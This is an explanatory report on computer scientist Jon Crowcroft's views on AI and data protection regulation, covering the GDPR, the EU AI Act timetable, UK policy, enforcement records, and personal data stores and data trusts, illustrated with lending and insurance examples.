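# Jon Crowcroft's views on AI regulation and data governance law

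## Who Jon Crowcroft is and which laws are at issue

Jon Crowcroft is a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge who works on the internet's infrastructure and on systems that protect personal data. In essays, talks and research papers, many of them with co-authors, he has argued that people need control over the data that others hold about them, and has questioned whether "governing AI" is a workable task. These views bear on two bodies of law. Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, sets duties for anyone who handles information about people. AI law, chiefly the EU AI Act of 2024, sets duties for those who build or use AI systems.

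### Career and writings

Crowcroft came to these questions from networking. He has held the Marconi chair of communications systems since October 2001, according to his University of Cambridge profile, and has worked mainly on traffic management, the protocols that connect one end of a network to the other, and multicast routing, which sends one stream of data to many receivers. He sat on the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, from 1996 to 2002. He also attended the first 50 meetings of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes the internet's standards, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Jon Crowcroft*.

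Crowcroft began working on AI later in his career. In his slides *Ten Years of Turing*, Crowcroft (2025) dates his involvement with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to July 2014, and recalls starting with "nearly zero" knowledge of AI. He was programme chair there from 2016 to 2018 and is now "researcher-at-large". His current research includes privacy-preserving analytics, which means drawing statistics from people's data without exposing individual records.

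He also has a stake of sorts in the debate, because he advises a firm that sells one of the remedies he discusses. *Jon Crowcroft's Home Page* lists his advisory boards, which include Dataswyft, the company behind the Hub-of-All-Things (HAT), a personal data account, and Matrix, an open standard for decentralised messaging.

Crowcroft's views appear in several kinds of document, some more trustworthy than others. The fullest statements of opinion are two essays he wrote with Hazem Danny Nakib. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Digital Public Infrastructures* concerns who should run shared online services. *Towards International Governance of AI?* ranges from a tax on AI to a virtual country where AIs would govern themselves. Crowcroft and Nakib offer its three proposals as a way of "starting us off thinking differently", so the essay is better evidence of the direction of their thinking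 than of a worked-out programme.

An earlier book chapter, *Redhouse Gases* (Crowcroft, Tyson and Mortier, 2020), is more useful for definitions. It defines centralisation by the ownership and management of online services, and leaves out hardware vendors and governments. It also warns readers that it contains "very personal views" and "potentially revisionist history". Papers from research projects, such as those on the personal data store Databox, are more reliable on what a system can do but less so on what the law should require, and they represent the views of a whole team.

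The slides from 2025 and 2026 need the most careful reading. In his May 2025 talk *a brief history of governance*, Crowcroft (2025) compares legal limits on data with personal data stores (PDS) in a single line: "Enforcement depends, and tends to be reactive where PDS proactive." The slide omits the reasoning behind this conclusion, including anything Crowcroft said aloud to support it. Posts on his personal blog are not reviewed, and are better evidence of when he held an opinion than of exactly what it was.

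### The GDPR

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which means any information relating to a living person whom someone can identify, directly or by combining it with other information. A name is personal data, and so is a customer number that a company can connect to a name, but truly anonymous statistics are not.

The main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's instructions, as a cloud host does for an online shop, and has fewer duties.

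A controller needs one of six lawful bases for each use of personal data: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. A company can therefore often process data lawfully without asking for consent. It must still collect no more than it needs, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete what it no longer has a reason to hold.

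Individuals have the right to know who is using their data and to get a copy. They can have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data erased or object to its use. A right of portability lets them move data they gave one service to another, if the original processing relied on consent or a contract. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

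Each EU country has a supervisory authority to enforce these rules. It can demand information, inspect premises, order a controller to change its practice, and ban a use of data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For many large American technology firms, that country is Ireland.

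### The EU AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which starts from data about a person, the AI Act regulates systems according to what they are for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, are legal but carry heavy duties. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules. For instance, a chatbot's maker must ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI falls into the lowest level, for which the act imposes few or no duties.

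The act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in a separate chapter. Their makers must keep technical documentation, give other developers the information they need to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Makers of these models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

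The act's duties take effect in stages. The EU has already moved some of the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Parliament and the Council adopted in mid-2026. The timetable below follows the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models; governance rules; most penalties |
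| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including openness duties; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as machinery |

In early December 2026, the bans and the duties on general-purpose models apply, but the rules for high-risk systems, which make up most of the act, do not yet. The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses will apply 16 months later than originally planned.

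One practical reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for writing the official "harmonised standards". A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the act. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice.

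The Omnibus also simplified duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary by the policy scholar Philip Haynes. It left the substance of the high-risk rules largely unchanged. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On that reading, the Omnibus mainly postponed the duties. The dates support this, but the postponement doesn't show whether the duties are excessive.

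### The UK

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR in domestic form as the UK GDPR. It has the same basic structure, with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some of its rules. Organisations may now let a machine make significant decisions alone in more situations than the EU allows, provided that they tell the person and let them comment, reach a human and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act also lets ministers set up "smart data" schemes, under which customers can tell a company to pass their data to another firm, and it provides for an Information Commission to replace the ICO. Ministers have brought the act into force in stages.

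The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Successive governments have left AI to existing regulators, who regulate it in the settings where people use it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace this policy to the late 2010s and note that in its 2021 strategy the government admitted the policy had drawbacks, including contradictory approaches across sectors and overlapping mandates. By September 2026 the relevant law was still spread across separate fields such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The ICO was apparently still working on a code of practice for AI in November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) ran an article on what to expect from it.

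In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Ministers have not agreed. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In its reply to the committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no AI bill and no timetable for one.

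Some powers over AI firms may come by another route, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment to the bill on AI incidents on 19 October. Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Even on that broad reading, the bill is about security, and Burnham conceded that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

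### One lender, two kinds of law

Suppose a lender in Spain buys a scoring model from a software firm. The lender feeds in each applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the model rejects anyone below a set score, with no human involved.

Under the GDPR the lender is the controller. If the software firm runs the model on its own servers and follows the lender's instructions, it is a processor. The lender probably does not need consent to use the data, since it can rely on the steps needed to enter a contract or on its legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans. It must tell applicants what it collects and why, give them copies of their data and correct mistakes. Because the decision is fully automated, Article 22 applies too. The lender may automate the decision only if the contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. In the contract and consent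 cases, a rejected applicant can ask for human review and contest the outcome. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. A firm that only supplies scores may therefore come under Article 22 as well.

The AI Act adds duties for the model itself. The European Commission names credit scoring as a high-risk use. The software firm, as the system's provider, will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data and design it for human oversight. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Omnibus left these three duties unchanged. The lender, as the deployer, will have to assess the system's effect on applicants' fundamental rights before using it, assign competent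 staff to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants about its use. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a lender also takes on the provider's duties if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it.

Those high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. For now, an applicant who wants to complain about how the lender used their data or reached its decision must rely mainly on data protection law. That law would still apply if the lender replaced the model with a points table its staff had written, but the AI Act would not, because it does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

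If the lender were in Leeds, no AI-specific law would apply. It would instead be subject to the UK GDPR, with the looser rules on automated decisions, and to consumer credit and equality law. Much of the burden would then fall on the lender, even if the fault lay in the model it had bought. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that UK law gives developers "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to find the fault.

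### Crowcroft's position in brief

Crowcroft thinks that legal limits on the use of personal data depend on enforcement, which tends to be reactive, whereas a personal data store protects people in advance. He and Nakib argue that the real value of AI lies in the data used to train it, and they doubt that the usual summits, standards and risk assessments are a sensible way to govern "intelligence". He favours remedies, most of them developed with co-authors, that would shift control of data and online services from the largest technology companies to individuals and communities, and return some of the wealth from AI to the public.

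## Why Crowcroft thinks data protection law is not enough

Crowcroft's main doubt about data protection law is that it acts too late. He distinguishes "physical" from "legal" ways of controlling personal data.

### Physical and legal control

In *Re-decentralization*, Crowcroft (2026) labels Databox, HAT and other personal data stores "physical", and data trusts and data lakes (large pools of raw data) "legal". He doesn't define either word, but judging by the examples, physical control means keeping data where others cannot reach it without the person's agreement, and legal control means that someone else holds the data but has duties about its use. He then lists legislation and limits on jurisdiction as an alternative, "not just GDPR".

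Crowcroft comes closest to explaining why enforcement "tends to be reactive" when he and his colleagues discuss reputation systems in *Redhouse Gases*. These systems penalise bad behaviour by damaging someone's standing. The paper calls them reactive because the penalty comes "too late for a particular misbehaviour" and works only as a general disincentive. The same reasoning fits a fine, which is useful mostly because it makes the next misuse less likely.

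### How each route handles the same misuse

From 2023, the Facebook app for Android suggested photos and videos from users' phones as possible posts. In doing so, it retrieved images and their metadata from around 20 million Italian phones without clearly telling people, according to Kitson (2026) in *Italy slaps Meta with €805m fine*.

The legal route first required someone to notice the feature. Investigators found that it was on by default, as Inquisitr's *Italy fines Meta €805 million over Facebook gallery suggestions* (2026) reports, so most users had little reason to notice it. A regulator then had to act, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an €805 million fine on 14 November 2026, about three years after the feature appeared. It gave Meta 60 days to switch the feature off by default and ask for separate consent. Meta plans to appeal, according to the Milwaukee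 Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy's €805 million fine over user photos*. The order can change how the app works in future, but it cannot undo any use Meta has already made of the photos.

With a personal data store, the app would have needed permission to access the photos. The owner could have refused, either directly or through rules set in advance. In that case, no photo would have left the store, and there would have been no disclosure to undo.

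However, the comparison makes the personal data store look more protective than it is. These photos were already on people's own phones, behind a permission request. The Garante objected partly because a single Android permission covered several of the app's functions, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Orders Facebook Gallery Changes, Fines Meta €805 Million* (2026). Someone who granted access to post one picture could therefore have given the suggestion feature access too. A personal data store would fail in the same way if its requests were as broad. Once the owner agrees and a copy leaves the store, protection depends on the law again.

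### Unequal power, expertise and motives

Crowcroft lists three "asymmetries" as challenges for what he calls "Governance 2.0". They concern the running of online infrastructure in general, but each would also make data protection law harder to enforce.

The first is the power of hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest cloud data centres. Crowcroft writes that they "are larger than countries/regulators; capture is almost total". Capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. The slide gives no example, but the Meta fine gives some idea of the difference in scale. €805 million is about 0.47% of the group's worldwide turnover, or less than two days' sales. The maximum fine under the GDPR is more than eight times that.

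Crowcroft asks how a lay person is "supposed to even understand". For example, a Facebook user would have needed to know how Android groups its permissions to see what the app could do. The owner of a personal data store still has this problem, because they must judge each request.

The note on motives is the most speculative. Crowcroft predicts that as AI systems gain agency, "even their owners/keepers will cease to comprehend", and he ends the line with a smiley. His point is unclear because the heading is about motive but the text is about understanding. He may mean that the systems will pursue aims their owners cannot follow. If so, the GDPR would be harder to apply, because its main duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the data. Crowcroft does not draw that conclusion himself, and he gives no evidence for the prediction in the slides.

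Leaks are another problem. Both sets of slides list "exfiltration detection and redress", which means discovering that someone has copied data out of a system and providing some remedy for the people affected. Crowcroft notes that bad actors can be hard to spot, puts a question mark after "redress" and observes that medieval societies used ostracism. An earlier talk paired redress with "asymmetric power" (Crowcroft (2024), in *Trustworthiness*). The 2026 slides treat trustworthiness as a technical challenge for decentralised systems, so the problem affects Crowcroft's own solution as well as the law.

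When attackers got into the outsourcing firm Capita, a security alert went off within 10 minutes, according to the ICO's *Objective 1*, a chapter of the UK regulator's report for 2025/26. But Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, and the attackers removed nearly a terabyte of data. The ICO fined the firm £14 million in October 2025. UK fines go to the state, so people whose data leaked must seek compensation separately.

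### Where data sits, who may read it and who holds the keys

Physical control involves more than keeping data at home. Crowcroft and Nakib argue that where data is stored, who may read or alter it, and who holds the keys that decrypt it are separate questions. Suppose a patient's medical record is on a foreign company's server, and only the patient has the key. The company can't read the record, but it can copy it, delete it or block access to it. If the record were instead on the patient's own laptop and a government agency had a copy of the key, local storage would give much less protection.

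Crowcroft thinks access rules alone are not enough because people make mistakes, insiders abuse their position, and outsiders can coerce whoever is in charge. Encryption adds a second barrier, but only if the right people hold the keys.

Their other argument is that a government "may be good now, but bad later", and a central store of data passes to whoever comes next. They attribute Germany's strict privacy laws to its experience of the Stasi, the East German secret police. A citizen might learn from an audit trail that the state had read their files, but this would be little help against a bad government. Even if the government as a whole stays good, one insider in a poorly designed system can do serious harm.

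A hostile government can repeal or ignore a data protection act, which is a stronger objection to relying on law than slow enforcement is. It cannot read encrypted data without the keys. It could still force people to hand them over, so encryption protects more against quiet mass surveillance than against direct coercion. Crowcroft and Nakib also acknowledge that if users hold the keys, the state finds it harder to use identity data for planning, "whether for good or for bad". They suggest that privacy technology could still let a government gather statistics without seeing individual records.

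The essay contrasts the GDPR with the UK's Investigatory Powers Act only in a parenthesis, "IPA v. GDPR", in a passage on how governments deal with companies, including through coercion. This probably refers to a tension in British law. The UK GDPR limits what a company may do with people's data, while the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the state make communications companies retain data, hand it over and, in some cases, remove encryption they have applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption option from the UK after the government reportedly issued a demand under the act. This example, which is not from the essay, shows that the law can influence who holds the encryption keys.

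*Redhouse Gases* gives the law a larger role. Crowcroft and colleagues agree that if data stays encrypted in storage, in transit and during processing, the location of the keys is what matters technically. But they accept that the location of the data also matters because of the GDPR, jurisdiction and redress. Someone seeking compensation needs a court with authority over whoever holds the data. People make mistakes, they point out, so there must be some means of recompense and some incentive to take care, which "inevitably will involve law unless you take data in to your own hands".

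### The enforcement record

Recent UK figures largely support the claim that enforcement is slow and depends on the regulator's willingness to act. David Erdos, a Cambridge law professor and longtime critic of the ICO's record, reports in *UK Regulatory Enforcement of Data Protection* that the regulator handled over 40,000 complaints in 2021–22 and issued four GDPR fines, which came to £183,000 after a later reduction. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, Erdos (2025) counted two fines for that year, against more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. The ICO's GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43 in a year.

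The table compares that year with the next, using figures from Erdos, the ICO and *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and two other lawyers at Stephenson Harwood.

| ICO enforcement of the UK GDPR | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | 2 (£3.8m) | 8 (£32.4m) |
| Reprimands | 9 | 7 |
| Enforcement notices | 0 | 2 |
| Breach reports that led to a formal investigation | 3% | 2% |
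| Complaints answered within 90 days | 30% | 27.4% |
| Complaints answered within six months | 98.4% | 69.5% |

The ICO now fines more heavily, but individuals wait longer for an answer. Some of its fines may also be overturned or reduced. Of the year's £33.8 million total, which includes fines for nuisance marketing, £18.3 million was still under appeal in July, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026).

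The ICO attributes the delays to demand. It received 22,680 complaints in the first three months of 2026, the most in any quarter, and its average open case was 124 days old (*Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026)). Demand plausibly explains the delays in 2025/26, when complaints almost doubled, but not those of the year before. Erdos points out that complaints rose by only 6.5% that year, while the share without a response within 90 days went from about 15% to 70%.

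People have few options when the ICO fails them. As Erdos explains, the courts have held that a tribunal can check whether the ICO followed the right procedure on a complaint, but not whether its response was adequate. The ICO's delays can also help the organisation at fault. Bishop and colleagues tell companies that slow handling gives them a greater "window of opportunity" to review their compliance and take mitigating steps.

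None of this establishes that capture is "almost total", and neither Erdos nor the Open Rights Group mainly blames control by large technology firms. Erdos blames the ICO's internal culture, weak accountability and a commissioner who was reluctant to use fines, along with government pressure on regulators to promote growth. He rejects lack of money as an explanation, because the ICO, with about 1,000 staff, is probably the best-resourced data protection authority in the world. The Open Rights Group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024) points to political pressure and the regulator's concern about resources.

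In one of the gravest cases, the Ministry of Defence released a spreadsheet in 2022 with details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. Including their families, this put up to 100,000 people at risk. *How Exposed?* (Erdos, 2025) says the ministry alerted the ICO in August 2023. The ICO issued no fine, enforcement notice or reprimand. It called the incident unacceptable but accepted the ministry's assurance that it had taken the steps needed to prevent another. A personal data store would probably not have prevented the leak, because the ministry needed the applicants' details to decide their cases.

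Fines in the EU are larger. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers of data to the United States, and Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in a survey of enforcement.

A fine may be overturned, however. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, after an investigation that began in March 2023. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court held that Italy had no right to judge the company, without finding OpenAI innocent. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the investigation began, but had one in Ireland by the time of the fine. Meta could raise a similar objection in its appeal, since Italy fined its Irish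 company.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) seems too sweeping in summing up the record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", because Italy had also fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million in 2025. In July 2026, Italy fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for assessing the risks to people's data too late, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports.

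### Where the law has changed conduct

Regulators can act well before they impose a fine. The Garante opened its case against OpenAI ten days after a breach showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and issued an emergency ban. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after adding clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. It made those changes well before the fine that the court annulled.

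The ICO also says it has changed companies' behaviour without fining them. Following its talks with the UK's most-visited websites, 99% of the top 1,000 now pass its checks on cookies, the small files that sites use to track visitors. It estimates that this gave 40 million people more control over tracking (ICO). Meta also moved to a consent-based model for targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram after talks with the ICO. These are the ICO's assessments of its own work, and passing a cookie check does not show that people understand what they accept. Still, these changes to ordinary business practice protect people who have never made a complaint.

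Some of this work happens before any misuse. By mid-2025 the Irish regulator was working with Meta on its plans to train AI on public posts, according to Slaughter and May. A critic might see regulatory capture in what a regulator might call prevention. The right description depends on what Meta gave up, which cannot be determined just from the fact that they held talks.

If legal pressure does change how companies make money, people may have less need for physical control of their data. Crowcroft and colleagues accept that removing the temptation to target advertising more precisely could be "a big step" towards not needing to store data locally.

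## Personal data stores, data ownership and data trusts

Crowcroft has helped design two personal data stores, Databox and the Hub-of-All-Things (HAT). His slides mention data trusts only as the legal counterpart of such stores, and other researchers developed that idea.

To compare the three, suppose an insurer offers a discount to careful drivers and asks one driver for six months of driving data. The car has recorded the speed, braking, time and place of every trip. The insurer needs only a measure of risk, but the full record would also show where the driver lives, prays and sees a doctor.

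### Databox

In *Personal Data* (2015), Chaudhry, Crowcroft and colleagues proposed the Databox as a device for the home, perhaps built into the broadband router. Some of its owner's data can stay with online services while the box keeps an index and controls access.

The insurer would send the box a small program, along with a request listing the data the program reads and what it returns. If the driver agreed, the program would run inside the box and send back a score calculated from the trip records, which would stay in the box. The box would log each step so that the driver or an outside auditor could check it later.

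This makes it practical to withdraw permission. If the insurer had its own copy of the trips, the driver could only ask it to delete them, but with a Databox the driver can stop the program from running next month. The driver still can't take back a score already sent, and a series of requests that each look harmless could together reveal a lot. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest releasing only results aggregated so heavily that nobody could trace them to a person. That would work for a survey of thousands of drivers, but not for an insurer setting one driver's premium.

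Many earlier systems had some or all of these features, but the paper concedes that none really succeeded, which it attributes to problems of trust, usability and cost. Databox owners keep their own encryption keys and can unplug the box, so they need to trust other companies less but the software more. Usability is harder still because most personal data is about several people. If a couple share a car, for example, it's unclear which of them may release data about its trips.

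Chaudhry and colleagues propose that people who refuse access to their data could pay for services with money instead. In the insurance case, they would pay a higher premium. The freedom to refuse would then be most useful to people who can afford to pay.

A Databox also cannot control copies of data that other companies already have. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting data on drivers' location and behaviour without proper consent and selling it to firms that supplied insurers. An insurer that can buy a carmaker's trip data does not need to ask the driver for it, and only the law can stop that sale.

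Crowcroft and colleagues report that the BBC adopted Databox as an open platform for uses such as compiling viewing statistics without revealing what any one person watched.

### HAT

HAT began in 2013 as a £1.2 million, publicly funded project at six universities. Irene Ng of the University of Warwick led it, and Crowcroft was a co-investigator, according to Design Informatics. HAT gives each person an online account that gathers copies of their data from apps, shops and household devices.

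The insurer's request would go through an exchange, which Crowcroft compares to a currency exchange in an undated essay for the Hub of All Things. The driver's account would already hold a copy of the trip data. If the driver accepted the insurer's terms, the two would make a contract covering, say, braking data from weekday commutes. In Crowcroft's blog post *Opening up the Billion Sided Market for our IoT data* (2016), bidders set prices openly, so the driver could compare offers. The driver might receive money, a discount or loyalty points. Unlike with Databox, the insurer could end up with some of the data itself, so the contract would have to govern what the insurer did with it.

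The company that hosts the account could also misuse the data. Crowcroft gives four reasons why it would have no incentive to cheat:

- Users can leave. He expected at least hundreds of providers in each country, and thought that switching would be as easy as changing internet provider.
- The exchange has a contract with every provider and can evict one that breaks the rules.
- Users pay the provider, and the exchange may pay it too, so "greed is counter-productive".
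- Providers need certification, although they can choose their own privacy techniques.

Switching and eviction only work after somebody notices the cheating, a weakness Crowcroft also sees in legal enforcement. Payment is a weak safeguard too, because a company with paying customers may still want more revenue. Crowcroft was less trusting by the time of *Redhouse Gases*, where he and his colleagues warn that "someone will always seek to extract all the possible value" from people's data. Of the four safeguards, only certification could catch a problem in advance, and its value depends on how reliable the certifier is.

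Crowcroft admits that, under this design, someone could identify people by querying many providers and matching the answers, and no single provider would easily notice. For example, a buyer might get anonymous trip and shopping records from different providers, then link them through the times and places of supermarket visits. He doubts that anyone "outside of law enforcement" would bother, since a buyer can pay to link data through the exchange, subject to its rules. But a buyer might want links that the rules forbid. His exception for law enforcement is also large, given Crowcroft and Nakib's warning that a good government may later turn bad.

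The research project ended in 2015, and HAT Data Exchange Ltd, now called Dataswyft, took over the technology. Dataswyft says it raised £1.8 million in September 2019 in a round led by the investment firm IQ Capital. Companies House's *Filing history for DATASWYFT LTD (09821157)* shows that IQ Capital's representative left the board in February 2024. By October 2024 the company had three employees, down from eight a year earlier, and owed £2.61 million more than it owned, according to the summary of its accounts in Endole's *Dataswyft Ltd*.

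The company was still active in 2026. It now sells a data wallet, in which people keep records from universities, banks or employers and use them to prove things such as student status. This is much narrower than the open market for personal data that Crowcroft described. He had imagined up to 10 billion personal clouds, but HAT had 1,400 account holders and 12 pilots in September 2018, the last date for which Ng gives a figure. Low take-up means that the market has had little real testing, but it does not show that the privacy design failed.

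### "Data isn't property"

HAT's supporters speak of people owning their data. Crowcroft promises in his essay to respect "the ownership of personal data", and Dataswyft says its wallet keeps data under people's "legal ownership". However, *Redhouse Gases* has a section headed "Data isn't property".

Its main argument is that data differs from physical property because it can be copied at almost no cost. A driver who gives an insurer a copy of their trip records still has the original, whereas they would lose a bicycle by giving it away. Crowcroft and colleagues add that data also differs from intellectual property because creating it may take no effort. It might be a waste product, such as the record of braking left by someone's drive to work.

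In place of ownership they put "control-over-use". They break this down into three principles from human-data interaction, a field that studies how people deal with data about themselves:

- **Agency** is the power to act. Can the driver share or delete a trip?
- **Negotiability** is the power to change the terms. Can the driver charge for access, refuse it or revoke it?
- **Legibility** means understanding the data and who knows what. Can the driver see how the insurer turns braking into a score?

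A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a driver might be free to refuse every term of a contract but not know what the score measures. The earlier Databox paper uses negotiability in a more social sense, to mean working things out with the other people the data concerns. That definition is more useful for the couple who share a car.

The chapter does not dismiss ownership altogether. It opens with a hypothetical example of someone who rents their shoes from a company that monitors how they walk and uses that data to send them advertisements. Buying the shoes would end that relationship, so owning a thing can protect privacy even if nobody owns the data it produces.

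### Whether HAT can do without property

HAT's legal model is closer to this view than its language suggests. Ng (2018), in *Can You Own Your Personal Data?*, agrees that people cannot meaningfully own data inside a company's systems, because the company mixes their data with its own and they have no practical way to use it or keep others out.

With HAT, the driver copies the trip data into a personal database, using either a legal right of access or the kind of software link through which apps already share data. The carmaker keeps its own copy and its own rights. The driver can use the new copy, exclude others from it and transfer rights over it. The driver could then give the insurer access to chosen data for a limited time, under a contract that Ng calls a "data debit".

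Ng therefore accepts that data is easy to copy and that copying leaves the original in place, and builds the model around this. The driver "owns" a database and a set of powers over one copy, which mostly amount to control over use. *Beyond Data Ownership* (2020) similarly argues that data property proposals in general really aim to strengthen consent and create a market. Crowcroft seems to have seen no conflict. His slides in *Privacy-Preserving Analytics in and out of the Clouds* (2018) equate HAT with "Databox in the Wild" and link to Ng's paper for its ownership model. *Redhouse Gases* itself counts HAT among the field's "initial successes".

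The two are harder to reconcile on selling data. Ng wants to create a new class of asset, with rights that people can transfer, and suggests treating HAT data as a currency. People can control how their data is used without a market for it, although Crowcroft and colleagues don't object to charging for access: "She who can access my data, owes me."

The legal basis for ownership is also weaker than the word implies. Ng relies on database rights, but in EU law this right belongs to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, and it protects substantial parts of the database rather than single facts. A driver whose account fills up automatically may have made no such investment, and so may not hold the right.

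Without a property right, the driver depends on encryption, data protection law and the contract. A contract normally binds only the people who make it. If the insurer passed the trip data to a marketing firm, the driver could sue the insurer for breach but might have no contractual claim against the firm.

Ownership can also shift responsibility to users. The privacy policy for the company's CheckD app, which Dataswyft (2026) updated in April, names the user as the "data controller" for data in the wallet. The label alone does not transfer a controller's duties from the company to the user, because those duties legally depend on who actually makes the decisions. Still, users may not realise that "owning" their data could make them responsible for it.

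### Data trusts

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher in Crowcroft's department, made the best-known proposal for data trusts in 2019. Their paper, *Bottom-up data Trusts*, rejects data ownership as "both unlikely and inadequate".

They think it unlikely because the law would never give people the kind of control over data that they have over a home. At best, people would have something like the rights of riverside landowners, who can use the water but must respect the needs of others along the river. For example, medical researchers can sometimes refuse a request to erase data.

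Ownership would be inadequate because the harm accumulates from many small decisions that companies make about people, using data that seems trivial on its own. Money is poor compensation for this, and few people have the time or knowledge to monitor every use. Owners of personal data stores face the same problem, although the Databox paper, which Crowcroft co-authored, speculates that people might manage their data "through some representative".

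In a data trust, the driver would join thousands of others, and the insurer would negotiate with their trustees. The trust's terms might allow a safety score but forbid any use of location. Trustees would owe members undivided loyalty, so they could not favour the insurer in return for a fee. They could also use the members' GDPR rights against the carmaker, for example to demand copies of the data or object to its sale. A large trust would have more bargaining power than a single driver, who loses a discount by refusing the insurer's terms. If the trust refused, the insurer could lose a whole group of customers.

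Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a data trust works whether or not data is property, because it depends on the rights that the law gives people. Members who disagreed with their trustees could move to another trust. But having more trusts to choose from would leave each with fewer members and so less bargaining power.

### How pilot trusts fared

The Open Data Institute, a UK non-profit, ran three government-backed data trust pilots that ended in March 2019. They covered wildlife recordings, food waste, and energy and parking data in Greenwich, according to Pinsent Masons. The institute found "huge demand", but the pilots were mainly about sharing data between organisations. Its chief executive, Jeni Tennison, said afterwards that people still needed to learn how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts (UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*).

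In Toronto, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned its plan for an Urban Data Trust after a public controversy. Artyushina (2021), in *Privacy in a sustainable data economy*, reports that critics suspected the plan was meant to put the city's data beyond the reach of Canadian privacy law. Artyushina also describes a working example, the Silicon Valley Regional Data Trust, through which schools and social services shared data with one another. Unlike the trusts Delacroix and Lawrence propose, it did not give individuals a trustee to bargain for them.

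Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) drew on a survey of 45 people who ran or studied such projects. It found that existing schemes did many of the things expected of a data trust, but that doing all of them "remains a challenge". The scheme closest to the driving example was Driver's Seat, a cooperative of gig drivers that analysed its members' data to help them improve their performance. The drivers owned it, and it had no independent trustees.

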